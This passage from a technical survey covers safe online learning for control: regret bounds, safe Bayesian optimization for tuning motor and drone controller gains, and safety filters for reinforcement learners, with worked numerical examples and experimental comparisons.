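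Sridharan and Yoo (2024) prove the general result in *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints*. Suppose a learner has a set of safe actions that it cannot expand, because even knowing the constraint exactly on those actions would not show that any other action is safe. If every action in the set is worse than the best safe action by at least c, any safe learner confined to the set has regret of at least cT over T rounds. This c is an exploration gap, in the terms used earlier, and it permanently raises the final error if regret is measured in tracking error.

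A small change to the example removes the problem. Suppose the vibration under A averages 0.3 if B is safe and 0.5 if it is not, and each measurement has a standard deviation of 0.2. The average of 25 measurements then has a standard deviation of 0.04, so comparing it with 0.4 gives the wrong answer less than 1% of the time. If B is safe, the learner loses 25 by waiting and nothing afterwards. The loss therefore depends on whether the safe actions give information about the others.

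In linear problems, safe actions usually reveal how the system responds to other actions. Sridharan and Yoo describe an exception in which the only safe action is zero, such as a motor that may apply no torque, so the learner never finds out how it responds to torque. If the learner may instead start with all actions up to some small size, it can take any promising action and shrink it towards zero until it is safe under every plausible constraint. For linear costs and constraints, this gives a regret bound of about √T, which doubles if the initial safe set is half the size. The LQR results rely on a similar assumption, that some known controller satisfies the constraint with a margin. They also rely on linearity, which lets the learner predict a machine's response to large commands from its response to small ones.

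The impossibility also depends on how strict the constraint is. If only the total violation matters, the learner can try B, measure the vibration and return to A if necessary. Sridharan and Yoo show that the learner then needs no extra assumptions about what its safe actions reveal, because it can use the action that looks best among those that might be safe.

### From a growth rate to a particular machine

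**Constants can matter more than rates.** If a learner's regret is C√T, reaching an average excess of ε takes C²/ε² steps. A safe learner with C = 10 needs a million steps to reach 0.01, a hundred times as many as an unconstrained learner with C = 1, even though both have the optimal rate. The T^(2/3) learner in the table also needs a million. Hutchinson and colleagues give their constant only as a polynomial in quantities such as the number of dimensions, 1/δ and the inverse of the starting controller's slack. Their theorem also applies only above a minimum run length that depends on the same quantities.

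The bound of Li and colleagues grows quickly with dimension. For n states, m controls and k constraints, it contains the factor (n²m² + n^2.5 m^1.5)√(mn + k). With upper and lower limits on every state and control, this is about 27 for a machine with two states and one control, and about 56,000 for a quadcopter model with twelve states and four controls. When the quadcopter's factor is multiplied by the 10,000 in the table, the bound allows an average excess of more than 500 per step over a million steps, which is useless as a prediction. The learner may do far better, since an upper bound only limits how badly it can do.

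These proofs assume a linear machine that never changes. Real joints have friction that depends on direction and gears with play in them, so the learner may find out little about large movements from small, safe ones. Drift also undermines the long-run argument. If the payload changes every 10,000 steps and the learner starts again each time, the average excess stays at 0.01 at the √T rate and 0.046 at the T^(2/3) rate, however long the machine runs. This calculation also assumes the starting controller is still safe after every change.

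A regret bound does not determine a particular device's final tracking error, because the cost includes control effort and because slow learning and a poor final result can produce the same regret. For example, a learner with a regret of 1,000 over a million steps may still have a cost 0.001 higher than the reference's at the last step.

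## Tuning controller gains safely by repeated trials

Tuning experiments can measure how many trials a particular motor axis needs and how accurately it ends up tracking, which a regret bound cannot predict. In the 2021 rotary-drive simulation described earlier, the safe method was slower than the comparison method but ended with the same tracking error. In a 2020 simulation of a linear axis, a different safe method ended with a worse score than the comparison method, and in one version it also broke the limit more often. Much of the difference between these results comes from how each safe method picks its next trial.

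### Predicting what untested gains will do

These methods all use a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the result at an untested setting from the results at tested ones and attaches an uncertainty to each prediction. The model assumes that similar settings give similar results. A formula called a kernel specifies how similar:

k(x, x′) = s² exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²)

Here s is the typical size of the variation across all settings. The length scale ℓ is roughly the distance over which the result at one gain remains informative about another. Given measurements y, the prediction at a new setting x has the mean and variance

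μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ(K + σₙ²I)⁻¹y

σ²(x) = s² − k(x)ᵀ(K + σₙ²I)⁻¹k(x)

where k(x) contains the kernel values between x and each tested setting, K contains those between the tested settings, and σₙ² is the variance of the measurement noise. The confidence bounds are μ(x) ± βσ(x), with β usually 2 or 3. A setting counts as safe if its upper bound for vibration is below the limit.

Suppose the vibration limit is 1 in the chosen units, with s = 1 and negligible noise. König and colleagues used a length scale of 30 for the position gain and started at a gain of 15. If a trial at 15 gives a vibration of 0.2 and β is 3, the prediction for a gain of 20 is 0.20 ± 0.50. The upper bound is about 0.7, so 20 is safe to try. For a gain of 30 the prediction is 0.18 ± 1.41, so 30 is not yet safe to try, even though the predicted vibration is low. The upper bound reaches 1 at a gain of about 23, which is the edge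 of the safe set after one trial. If a second trial at 23 gives 0.35, the edge moves to between 34 and 35.

The choice of β matters a great deal. With β = 2, the first edge would be at about 28 instead of 23. Theorists have derived values of β for which the bounds hold with high probability at every setting and in every trial. Stenger and colleagues note, however, that these values are often conservative and depend on a measure of the unknown function's complexity. Most practitioners therefore set β by rule of thumb. The method is then still generally cautious, but the formal guarantee often no longer holds.

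### SafeOpt: expanding in every direction

SafeOpt needs a safe seed, at least one setting known to satisfy every limit. It then repeats five steps:

1. Fit one Gaussian process to the tracking error and one to each quantity that has a limit.
2. Collect the settings whose upper bounds are below all the limits. These form the current safe set.
3. Within this set, mark every setting that could still be the best, because its lowest plausible error is below the highest plausible error of every other safe setting.
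4. Also mark the settings near the edge whose measurement could add new settings to the safe set.
5. Test the marked setting with the widest bounds.

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause brought this approach to control engineering in 2016 by using it to tune the position controller of a physical quadrotor. The original SafeOpt required users to specify how steeply the constrained quantity could change with the gains, which engineers rarely know. The quadrotor version instead used the confidence bounds directly, as in step 2, and this change carried over to later tuning methods.

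Step 4 makes SafeOpt slow. With one gain, the safe set has only two edges, but with three gains and ten values of each, a safe set that fills the whole block has 1,000 settings, 488 of them on its surface. SafeOpt does not have to test them all, because each trial also gives information about neighbouring settings. But it may spend many trials extending the safe set towards gains too sluggish to be useful.

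### GoOSE: expanding towards a goal

GoOSE, which Turchetta and colleagues introduced in 2019, expands the safe set only toward settings the optimizer proposes. It tracks a pessimistic set of settings that are safe even if the vibration is as high as the bounds allow, and an optimistic set that also includes settings that might turn out to be safe.

An ordinary optimizer proposes the most promising setting in the optimistic set. If this setting is also in the pessimistic set, GoOSE tests it. Otherwise, GoOSE tests settings on the edge of the pessimistic set, starting with the one nearest the proposed setting, until it can classify the proposed setting as safe or no remaining edge setting could show that it is safe. In the second case, the optimizer has to propose another setting. In the example above, if the optimizer proposes a gain of 34, GoOSE tests 23 and then 34. It never explores the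 lower edge, at a gain of about 7.

König and colleagues adapted the method for a machine that has to keep running. They estimated the steepness of each constraint from the Gaussian process and replaced the search over a fine grid with a particle swarm, in which a group of candidate settings moves through the search space, guided by the best settings found so far. When the lowest plausible error for the next candidate is no real improvement on the best result so far, the search stops and the machine runs with the best known gains.

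### Constrained Bayesian optimization: weighing risk against improvement

Constrained Bayesian optimization (CBO) requires only the final setting to satisfy the limits. A common version scores each candidate as

(expected improvement) × (probability of satisfying the limits)

and tests the candidate with the highest score. Suppose one setting has an expected improvement of 0.1 and a 99% chance of being within the limits, while another has 0.5 and 50%. Their scores are 0.099 and 0.25, so CBO tests the second, even though it is as likely as not to break a limit. A safe method with β = 3 requires a probability of about 99.9% and would test neither until it knew more.

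### Twice the trials, the same error

In 2021, König and colleagues compared the safe method GoOSE with CBO in simulations of a rotary drive. They ran each method ten times from the same cautious gains, with different simulated noise in each run. They also evaluated a grid of 550 gain combinations to find the best permitted one.

GoOSE needed a median of 35.5 trials and CBO 18. Both reached an error of 1.25 thousandths of a degree, the lowest on the grid, with almost identical gains. GoOSE never broke a limit. CBO's violation rate was 27.8%, or 5 of 18 trials, and some of these far exceeded the acceptable vibration.

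GoOSE therefore used 17.5 more trials and avoided 5 violations, or 3.5 extra trials for each violation avoided. If recovering from a violation takes longer than 3.5 trials, GoOSE finishes sooner. When a trial takes a few seconds, resetting an emergency stop by hand could easily take longer than 3.5 trials.

Both methods reached the same final error, but the range they could search may have limited their final accuracy. The best position gain and the best time constant were both at the edge of that range, and a wider range might have shown a difference between the methods.

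The team also simulated a gradual change, in which the drive's damping rose steadily over 300 trials. GoOSE took time as an extra input and gave old measurements less and less weight. It stayed within the limits in all ten repetitions, but on average it met its stopping condition in only 74 of the 300 trials and was still searching in the rest.

### Re-adapting on the physical drive

On the physical drive in 2021, the team ran only the safe method. In one experiment they changed the feed-forward gain, which scales the part of the command computed directly from the reference instead of from the tracking error. They began at the normal value of 1 and switched four times to values between 0.9 and 1.1, running 50 trials at each value. The learner was given the current value and broke no limits. It had not converged after 50 trials at the first value but needed only 16 at the last, because trials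 at one value also provided information about the others.

In the friction experiment described earlier, the learner recovered within 10 trials after the team added elastic bands. When they removed the bands, it adapted almost immediately because it could reuse what it had learned. It inferred the friction from the average torque, so it needed no separate input about the bands. The experiments did not test an unsafe method on the same drive, so they don't show how much the safety limits slowed re-adaptation.

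The same group also tested the learner without information about the change. In simulation, as the damping rose, it kept using aggressive gains that were no longer safe. On the physical drive, it kept the gains it had found for the first feed-forward value. No later setting could beat the best recorded score, so the search met its stopping condition and ended almost immediately. The tracking error was higher than with the extra input. The vibration limit mostly held, but some trials exceeded the limit on maximum tracking error.

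This failure is easy to miss because it looks like fast convergence. If a tuner stops within a few trials of a known change and keeps its old best gains unchanged, an engineer should retest them under the new condition before believing the result.

### The grinding machine

A year earlier, Khosravi, König and colleagues (2020), in *Safety-Aware Cascade Controller Tuning Using Constrained Bayesian Optimization*, had judged safe tuning less favourably. They tuned the linear axis that moves a grinding machine's wheel. The score combined the overshoot on arrival, the error during grinding and the largest error on departure. The safety limit capped the overshoot.

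They compared CBO with SafeOpt in simulation, tuning two gains. Each method started with 15 trials in a region that an earlier grid search had shown to be safe, then ran 50 more. They tested two versions of SafeOpt. One fitted its length scales to the 15 initial trials, while the other used shorter length scales and a larger assumed variation, which made it more cautious. The table gives the results, with 95% confidence intervals for the final cost.

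| Method | Final cost (×10⁻⁴) | Median violations |
|---|---|---|
| CBO | 1.50 ± 0.006 | 1 |
| SafeOpt, fitted length scales | 1.55 ± 0.02 | 5 |
| SafeOpt, cautious length scales | 1.59 ± 0.13 | 0 |

The best cost on the grid was 1.505, so CBO essentially found the optimum. The fitted version of SafeOpt ended about 3% above it and the cautious version about 6% above. The interval for the cautious version includes CBO's result, so only the fitted version's 3% gap is clear. Both versions also took more than twice as long to compute as CBO.

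SafeOpt, although designed to be safe, broke the limit five times as often as CBO, which is allowed to break it. Khosravi and colleagues explain that the best gains were far from the limit. CBO went to them directly, whereas SafeOpt kept testing near the edge of its safe set to expand it. SafeOpt's bounds were also too narrow there because it had estimated the length scales from only 15 trials.

On the physical machine, the team ran only CBO and took additional precautions. They raised each gain from its normal value until the position error showed strong vibration, which took 26 experiments, and then kept the search below 75% of these critical gains. After 15 initial trials, the search finished in 5 more, but it relied on the 41 earlier experiments to make those 5 reasonably safe. Over the full 46 experiments, tuning cut the overshoot on arrival by half compared with the normal gains.

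Results on the physical machine also weakened the case for CBO. In simulation, the best gains were far from the limit, but on the machine they were right at the edge of the permitted range. Extra forces during grinding could have made the machine unstable at those gains, so the team added a penalty for getting close to the critical gains.

### Why the two studies disagree

SafeOpt explores the whole edge of its safe set, while GoOSE explores only the part that leads towards its goal. This difference alone could explain much of the gap, although no one has run both methods on both machines.

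CBO also had an easier task in the 2020 tests on the grinding axis. It began with 15 trials across a region already known to be safe, and its target was well inside the limits. On the rotary drive, it began with a single cautious setting and had to raise the gains a long way without knowing where vibration would start. That explains why it broke a limit in 5 of 18 trials on the rotary drive but only once in a typical run of 50 on the grinding axis.

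Khosravi and colleagues stopped every run after 50 trials, while König and colleagues counted the trials until each method found its best gains. If the 2021 runs had all ended after 18 trials, about half of the CBO runs would have found their best gains, but at least half of the GoOSE runs would not have. GoOSE would then have appeared less accurate when it was only slower. Similarly, the 3% gap in 2020 might have closed with more trials.

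The 2020 result shows that one safe method, given a fixed number of trials, wasted some of them exploring the edge of the safe region when the optimum was far from the safety limit. It does not show that safe tuning must give up accuracy.

### Spending a violation budget

An engineer can allow a limited amount of violation rather than forbidding violations or ignoring them. *VABO* (Xu, Jones and colleagues, 2021) gives the learner a violation budget B for the whole search. Each violation uses up part of the budget according to its size, and the learner may test a setting only if, with high probability, doing so will use no more than a chosen fraction of what remains. Among the settings that pass, it picks the one with the best CBO score. The search ends early if the budget runs out.

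The experiment charged each trial the square of its excess over a temperature limit, in kelvin, against a total budget of 10. Ten trials that each exceeded the limit by 1 kelvin would use up the budget, as would a single trial that exceeded it by 3.2 kelvin. The method's guarantee covers the whole search. For a 95% chance of completing 20 trials within budget, each trial must stay within its allowance with a probability of about 99.74%.

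Xu and colleagues tested the method in 2021 on a detailed simulation of a cooling system. It adjusted a valve and two fan speeds to save power while keeping the refrigerant leaving the compressor below 331 kelvin. After 20 trials with a budget of 10, it reduced power by about 9% compared with the best safe starting point. It improved slightly faster than CBO, whose total charge was more than ten times the budget, and much faster than a version of SafeOpt. The sizes of these effects may not carry over to a motor axis, because the experiment tuned set-points to reduce power use rather than gains to reduce tracking error.

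With a violation budget of zero, the method still found better settings faster than SafeOpt, so permission to break limits cannot explain that gain. Xu and colleagues suggest that SafeOpt wasted trials enlarging its safe set, while their method enlarged it only where this helped the optimization. This supports the exploration-based explanation of the 2020 result and suggests that an engineer should try a goal-directed safe method before allowing violations.

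A violation budget is reasonable when small, brief violations do little harm, as is often the case with temperature limits. According to Xu and colleagues, a compressor that runs slightly too hot for a short time suffers little, but a large excess can damage its motor winding insulation even if brief. A budget makes less sense for an end stop, because a carriage that overshoots by a few millimetres has already crashed. It also makes less sense when the constrained quantity rises abruptly, as vibration does near instability. The learner may then predict a small violation and cause a very large one, and the guarantee holds only if the learner's model is right.

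### What engineers do now

A September 2026 review by Stenger and colleagues covers 110 papers that tuned controllers on hardware. Of these, 57 used Bayesian optimization without extensions, while only 16 used safe exploration and 10 used constrained optimization. Engineers often avoid the worst settings by choosing a sensible controller structure and a narrow search range. Some also assign a fixed penalty to any aborted trial, but a badly chosen penalty creates a sudden jump in the scores that a Gaussian process models poorly.

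Most safe methods used on hardware have fixed length scales and a fixed β. The review identifies choosing these values before tuning starts as an open problem and calls for a demonstration outside the laboratory. One alternative does not rely on the length scale for safety and assumes only a maximum steepness and bounded noise. Menn and colleagues used it in 2024 to tune a car's steering controller. The engineer still has to supply this maximum steepness, which a simulation might help estimate.

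In 2024 Holzapfel and colleagues tuned the position controller of a physical quadcopter whose behaviour changed over time in ways the learner could not measure directly. Their safe method discards old data when it detects a change. This avoids the failure on the rotary drive, where scores from an earlier condition remained in the model.

A newer study, *Performance-driven Constrained Optimal Auto-Tuner for MPC* (Gassol Puigjaner, Prajapat and colleagues, 2025), does compare safe and unsafe tuning on hardware, using a 1:28 scale race car. The car's controller plans a short distance ahead by minimizing a cost function, and the tuner adjusts the weights in that function. Like GoOSE, the tuner picks a promising goal and expands the safe set towards it. The study reports fewer violations and lower total regret than with plain Bayesian optimization and other methods, both in simulation and on the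 physical car.

The constraint in this study was a minimum level of performance, such as a maximum lap time. This makes a hardware comparison practical, because a violation means a slow or unfinished lap and does not necessarily damage the car. It also makes the comparison easier for a safe method, because the best setting is automatically the one furthest from the limit, as in the 2019 simulations by Turchetta and colleagues. Every slow lap also adds to the regret, so avoiding slow laps reduces both violations and regret. The study is therefore good evidence for goal-directed exploration, but it provides little evidence about vibration limits that exclude the fastest gains.

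### Signs that a search has gone wrong

A safe set may stop growing because it has reached the real limit or because the learner is too uncertain to expand it further. The predictions at the edge of the set usually show which. If the vibration limit is 1 and the predicted vibration is 0.95 with a narrow interval, there is little room left. If the prediction is 0.5 with an upper bound of 1, repeated trials near the edge may narrow the bounds and let the set grow. The version of GoOSE used on the rotary drive tests an edge setting only while its bounds are wider than a chosen tolerance, so a tolerance that is too large can stop the expansion early.

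Wrong length scales can make a search either dangerous or slow. In the earlier example, the learner with a length scale of 30 accepted a gain of 23 because it estimated the probability of a violation at about 1 in 1,000. If the correct length scale is 15, the probability is about 1 in 20. Stenger and colleagues cite a 2019 study of a physical autonomous race car in which wrong model parameters led to safety violations. If the length scales are too short, the learner stays safe but takes needlessly small steps, as the cautious version of SafeOpt may have done in 2020.

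An engineer can check the length scales by comparing each measurement with the interval predicted before the trial, with measurement noise included in the interval. If the model is correct and β = 3, about 1 measurement in 370 should fall outside. Two misses in 30 trials would happen only about 3 times in 1,000, so they are good reason to stop and revise the model. The engineer should check both vibration and tracking error, since a model can predict one well and the other badly.

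The hardest problem to notice is a better region of gains that is cut off from the safe seed, because the learner still converges to the reachable optimum with narrow bounds and no violations, as SafeOpt did on the Furuta pendulum in 2021. Evidence of such a region has to come from outside the search. Khosravi and colleagues evaluated a fine grid of gains in simulation in 2020, and an engineer can use such a grid to look for a second group of good settings beyond an unsafe band. If the engineer finds one and can show that a setting inside it is safe on the physical machine, that setting can serve as a second seed, and the learner can explore both regions without crossing the band.

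## Filtering the actions of a reinforcement learner

A gain tuner can check safety once per trial, because the gains stay fixed while the machine moves. A reinforcement learner chooses a new action at every time step, perhaps 50 times a second, and any one of these actions could make a crash unavoidable. A safety filter therefore checks each action before it reaches the machine. In theory, a perfect filter does not lower final performance below the constrained optimum. In simulated drone flights from 2024, a learner trained with an imperfect filter scored about 2% higher than the best comparison controller flown with the filter, and 6.5% lower than the best one flown without it.

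### The smallest safe correction

Many filters replace an unsafe action with the nearest safe one, which leaves the learner as much control as possible. A **predictive filter** finds this action by using a model of the machine to plan a short sequence of commands. The sequence must keep every predicted state within the limits and end in a state from which a simple backup controller can keep the machine safe indefinitely. The filter applies the first command, then plans again at the next step.

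Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, use this kind of filter on a small quadrotor. Among all the safe sequences, their filter picks the one that minimises

Σ w(j) ‖π(z_j) − u_j‖², summed over j = 0, …, M − 1

Here z_j is the predicted state j steps ahead, π(z_j) is the action the learner would propose there, u_j is the planned command and w(j) is a weight. With M = 1, only the immediate correction counts. Because no model is exact, the filter also tracks the set of all states the drone could reach if the model is wrong by up to a stated amount, and must keep the whole set within the limits.

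In this example, the carriage from earlier approaches an end stop at 0.9 metres per second and needs about 20 millimetres to stop at its full braking of 20 metres per second squared. The filter acts every 10 milliseconds, and the learner always proposes to hold the speed. At 30 millimetres from the stop, one more step at this speed leaves 21 millimetres, which is just enough to stop in, so the filter lets the action through. At 21 millimetres, another such step would leave only 12, which is too little. The smallest safe correction is then a deceleration of about 18 metres per second squared, almost full braking.

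A **barrier-function filter** intervenes earlier and more gently. It uses a function h that is positive inside a known safe set and zero on its edge. In the usual form, the filter picks the action closest to the proposal that satisfies

dh/dt ≥ −κh

where κ is a positive number chosen by the designer. Deep inside the set, h is large and the condition rules out very little. Near the edge, h may fall only slowly, and on the edge it may not fall at all. For a carriage at distance d and speed v, with maximum braking a, a suitable h is the spare distance d − v²/2a. With κ = 50 per second, the filter starts to brake the carriage 38 millimetres from the stop, and at 30 millimetres it demands a deceleration of about 9 metres per second squared.

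With the gentler braking, the carriage falls behind any reference that brakes later. At 30 millimetres it could safely hold its speed for another step, but this would violate the barrier condition. A larger κ makes the braking later and more abrupt. With κ = 200, it starts at about 25 millimetres.

A predictive filter has to solve an optimisation problem at every control step. A barrier-function filter can run much faster, but the designer first has to find a suitable h, which is difficult for a complicated machine. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues add that barrier functions don't by themselves guarantee that the correction stays within the motors' limits.

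### Which action the learner should store

A reinforcement learner improves its policy from records that each contain a state, an action, a reward and the next state. When the filter corrects an action, the record could contain either the proposed action or the one the machine carried out. The right choice depends on the learning algorithm.

An on-policy algorithm must store the proposed action, because its update makes the stored action more or less likely depending on what followed, and this calculation is valid only for actions that the current policy produced. The filter then counts as part of the machine, so "hold the speed" at 21 millimetres from the stop is a command that causes hard braking. An off-policy algorithm can learn from another controller's data, so it may store either the proposal or the correction. If it stores the correction, it learns from the filter as it would from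 an expert.

Storing the proposal has a drawback. At 21 millimetres, every proposal from gentle braking to full acceleration leads to the same correction, the same next state and the same reward. The data contain no reason to prefer one of these proposals to another, so the learner may go on making unsafe ones. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty from the reward during training:

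r − α ‖proposed action − applied action‖²

A policy that never needs correcting incurs no penalty, so in principle the best safe policy remains optimal. In practice, a learner with a high α may avoid useful actions near the limit as well as unsafe ones.

### Why a perfect filter loses nothing in the end

In October 2025, Oh and colleagues published a theorem about the perfect filter described earlier, which changes an action only if the action could take the machine out of the largest invariant safe set. According to the theorem, training with this filter never causes a violation, and any algorithm that converges on ordinary problems of this kind also converges with the filter, reaching a result as good as the constrained optimum.

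The proof of the third claim is short. Let V(s) be the highest total reward that a safe policy can expect from state s, with a reward t steps ahead discounted by γ^t for some γ below 1. This function satisfies

V(s) = max [ r(s, a) + γ E V(s′) ]

where s′ is the next state and the maximum runs over the safe actions a. For a learner with a filter, the maximum runs over all proposals instead, but each proposal counts only through the action the filter turns it into. The filter leaves every safe action alone and turns every unsafe one into a safe one, so the actions that can result are exactly the safe ones. The two maxima are therefore equal. Because γ is below 1, the equation has only one solution, so the best achievable reward is the same in both problems.

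The same reasoning applies to a stricter filter, provided it leaves permitted actions unchanged and replaces all others with permitted ones. The learner can then approach the best policy that uses only permitted actions. For the carriage with κ = 50, this is the best policy that starts braking 38 millimetres from the stop. The filter's strictness therefore limits final performance, however long the learner trains.

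So the theorem depends heavily on the assumption that the designer has the largest safe set. Standard methods compute it on a grid of states, which Oh and colleagues consider impractical above six continuous dimensions. The quadrotor model of Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues has twelve. A neural network can approximate the set for systems with more dimensions, but the resulting filter may let unsafe actions through or block safe ones, and the network also has to be trained. In experiments by Oh and colleagues, training the filter took 2 million simulated steps, while training on each task took only 100,000 to 150,000. They point out that one filter can serve any number of tasks, so its training is shared among them, but only if the machine and its limits stay the same.

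The theorem also requires the machine's dynamics to stay fixed, but many engineers want online learning because loads and friction change. A heavier payload lengthens the carriage's stopping distance, so a filter computed for the lighter one would brake too late. If the payload becomes lighter instead, the old filter is still safe but stricter than it needs to be, which reduces accuracy until someone updates the filter.

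Finally, the claim about performance holds only in the limit of unlimited training. The theorem does not bound the number of steps, and the paper leaves the speed of convergence to future work. A filter could make learning ten times slower without contradicting the theorem. The filter also does not make an algorithm converge. The convergence proofs still require their usual conditions, such as enough exploration, which must now hold for the actions that get past the filter.

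### Approximate filters in simulation

Oh and colleagues tested approximate filters on the two simulated car tasks described earlier, circling inside a wall and driving to a goal, both from the Safety Gymnasium benchmark. The observations have 40 and 72 dimensions, far too many for a grid. The team first trained a fallback policy to keep the car safe and a network to estimate how safe each state is, then built two filters from them.

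The value-based filter switches to the fallback when the network's estimate is too low. The rollout-based filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback, and accepts the action only if the car comes almost to rest without a violation. A stationary car is safe, so this check doesn't depend on the network's estimate being right.

The rollout-based filter allowed no violations in five runs of each task. The value-based filter allowed some, though fewer than either comparison method. On the goal task, both filtered learners ended with about the same reward as the unfiltered one. On the circle task, the rollout-based filter improved the final reward, but the value-based filter left it roughly level with the unfiltered learner's, so filtering alone does not explain the improvement. Constrained policy optimization, which limits the average safety cost without a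 filter, learned far more slowly on both tasks. After much longer training, it caught up with the others on the goal task but stayed below the rollout-based learner on the circle task.

These results support the practical claim that a good filter need not reduce final reward, but they are a weaker test of the theorem. The best safe policy cannot beat the best policy overall, so if the unfiltered learner finished with less reward than a filtered one on the circle task, it probably had not reached its own best. The team also tried several thresholds for the value-based filter and kept the one with the highest reward and fewest violations, which makes its results look somewhat better than a first attempt would. The rollout-based filter used the simulator as its model. On a physical car, it would need a safety margin to allow for errors in the model.

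### A simulated drone with and without its filter

The 2024 experiments by Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues come closer to measuring tracking error. In simulation, a 50-hertz controller had to fly a Crazyflie, a palm-sized quadrotor, around a figure-eight in 5 seconds. Position limits cut off the outermost 5% of the path, and speed, tilt and rate of turn were also limited. The reward at each step was exp(−2d²), where d is the distance in metres from the reference position, so a perfect flight would score 250.

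The safe learner differed from the baselines in three ways. The filter checked its actions during training, it received the penalty for corrections, and it started each episode from a state in which the filter could find a safe plan. Some of the baselines received a fixed penalty β whenever they broke a limit. The team trained each version five times and tested the final policies from 100 safe starting points, with and without the filter.

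| Learner | Score with filter | Score without filter | Jerkiness of commands, with filter | Training steps that broke a limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, β = 0 | 200.2 | 222.1 | 16.4 | 82.8% |
| Baseline, β = 0.01 | 208.3 | 229.0 | 10.0 | 78.0% |
| Baseline, β = 0.1 | 210.3 | 222.2 | 4.7 | 67.0% |
| Safe, α = 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 7.5 | 0.22% |
| Safe, α = 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 3.8 | 0.22% |
| Safe, α = 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 | 3.0 | 0.22% |

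The best safe learner scored 214.1. For an engineer who has already decided to fly with the filter, the relevant comparison is with the best baseline score under the same condition, 210.3, so training with the filter raised the score by about 2%. The scores without the filter show how much performance is lost to safety. The best of these is 229.0, and the safe learner's score is 6.5% lower. But that baseline received a small penalty for violations during training. The baseline with β = 0, which is the same learner with all enforcement removed, scored 222.1, which reduces the loss to 3.6%.

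For the baseline with β = 0.01, adding the filter after training reduced the score from 229.0 to 208.3. Training with the filter from the beginning gave a score of 214.1, recovering a little over a quarter of the drop. The remaining 15 points may come from the limits themselves, the filter's margin or unfinished learning, but the experiment cannot separate these causes.

Much of the drop is due to **distribution shift**, a mismatch between the conditions in which a policy learned and those in which it operates. A policy trained without the filter has learned how the drone responds to its commands, and the filter changes some of those responses. The mismatch is far worse when a policy is trained with the filter and then flown without it. The safe learner with α = 1 scored only 31.2 without its filter, because it had come to rely on the corrections. With α = 10 it scored 210.7 either way, but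 it still broke limits when flown unfiltered. An engineer therefore can't use the filter only for training and then remove it.

The mismatch can also cause **chattering**, in which a policy repeatedly pushes against a limit and the filter pushes back. Suppose a carriage policy learned to hold its speed right up to the stop. The filter brakes for one step, which leaves a little spare distance, so the policy speeds up and the filter brakes again. The motor commands alternate rapidly and the carriage follows neither plan well. The table shows chattering as the change in commands from step to step. Training with the filter more than halved the figure for the unpenalised baseline, and a higher α reduced it further. The commands were smoothest at α = 100, but the score had fallen to 202.4. Chattering also decreased in every version when the filter took the next two corrections into account during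 the tests (M = 2 in the formula above) instead of one.

### Faster in steps, slower in seconds

The safe learner reached 80% of its final score ten times faster than the unpenalised baseline reached 80% of its own. These marks were about 171 and 160 respectively. The safe learner's lead was smaller at a score of 200, which the baseline took 2.5 times as many steps to pass. The lead was also smaller against the fastest baseline, which had β = 0.01. The fastest safe learner, with α = 10, reached its 80% mark seven times faster than that baseline, which took 1.8 times as many steps to pass 200.

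The improvement was not due to the filter alone. In separate tests of the three changes, starting from safe states sped up learning significantly. An unfiltered learner could also start from such states, though it would need something like the filter to identify them.

Each training step took about five times as long with the filter, 11.6 milliseconds instead of 2.3, because the filter had to solve its planning problem. In computing time, the safe learner therefore reached 80% of its final score about twice as fast as the unpenalised baseline, but took about twice as long to reach a score of 200. On a physical drone, however, a 50-hertz controller has a fixed 20 milliseconds per step, so a filter that finishes within that time causes no delay. For the later hardware tests, the team used a slower simulator that included the drone's own software, and a training step took 16.4 milliseconds with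 the filter and 14.4 without.

### What the real drone's scores mean in centimetres

The hardware tests used policies that had finished training in simulation, so they measure final performance, not the speed of learning on a real drone. The drone had to complete a flat figure-eight twice in 15 seconds at 25 control steps per second, for a maximum score of 375. Each policy flew five times with the filter active. The best safe learner scored 316.1 and the best baseline 311.7, a gain of 1.4%. The unpenalised baseline scored 263.5. The team reports no scores for unfiltered flights of the real drone, so this comparison shows the benefit of training with the filter but not any loss in score from using it.

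The reward formula gives a sense of scale. A drone that always stayed at distance d from its reference would earn exp(−2d²) at every step, so a total score of R corresponds to

d = √( −½ ln(R/375) )

This gives 29.2 centimetres for 316.1 and 30.4 for 311.7, a difference of 1.2 centimetres. For the unpenalised baseline it gives 42.

These are equivalent constant offsets, not measured tracking errors, because the real distance varied during the flight and very different flights can have the same score. For example, a drone that was exactly on its reference for 82% of the steps and a metre away for the rest would score almost the same, about 317, with a mean error of 18 centimetres and a root-mean-square error of 42. The root-mean-square error must be at least as large as the equivalent offset, because the reward falls less steeply as the squared distance grows. It was therefore at least 29.2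 centimetres for the safe learner and at least 30.4 for the baseline, but either could have had the larger error.

The position limit can explain only a small part of an offset this large. The drone had to stay within 0.95 metres of the centre, while the reference went out to about 1 metre. A drone that tracked the reference perfectly within that limit would have a root-mean-square error of 1.6 centimetres along the length of the figure, by the earlier calculation for a sinusoid with its peaks cut off.

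The safe learner scored higher but also flew more roughly. Its commands changed about 39% more from step to step than the best baseline's. With α = 10 the difference was only 7%, but the score fell to 305.5, below the baseline's. The filter was also less strict than its theory requires. The model's largest error was 0.127, but there were many outliers, so the team designed the filter for errors up to 0.052, the mean plus three standard deviations. They also softened the limits so that the filter could always find a solution.

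### When abrupt corrections stall the learner

The theorem supports using a filter that intervenes as late as possible, but late interventions are abrupt. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) argues that this makes learning harder. Many reinforcement learners have a second network, the critic, which estimates the long-run value of each action, and the policy improves by following the slope of this estimate. Where the filter turns many proposals into the same action, the critic has no differences in outcome to learn from. Just outside that region, a small change in the state abruptly switches control to a different controller, which is hard for a smooth function to represent.

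Their alternative, AutoSafe, blends the learner's action with that of a safe fallback controller:

applied action = (1 − λ) × proposed action + λ × fallback action

The weight λ rises smoothly from 0 in the middle of the safe set to 1 at its edge. Because the learner's action has some influence until the edge, the critic can measure the effect of changing it. The blend also multiplies the learner's random exploration by 1 − λ, so the learner explores less where a mistake would be dangerous. A second parameter, which the learner adjusts during training, controls how late λ rises. When 30% of the safety margin remains, λ is 0.59 at one setting of this parameter and 0.22 at a sharper one.

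Cao and colleagues compared AutoSafe with an unfiltered learner and two hard filters in simulation, with five runs each. One filter, Simplex, gives full control to the same fallback controller AutoSafe uses as soon as a measure of safety falls to a threshold. The other uses a barrier function. The table gives the mean reward, with the number of violations in brackets.

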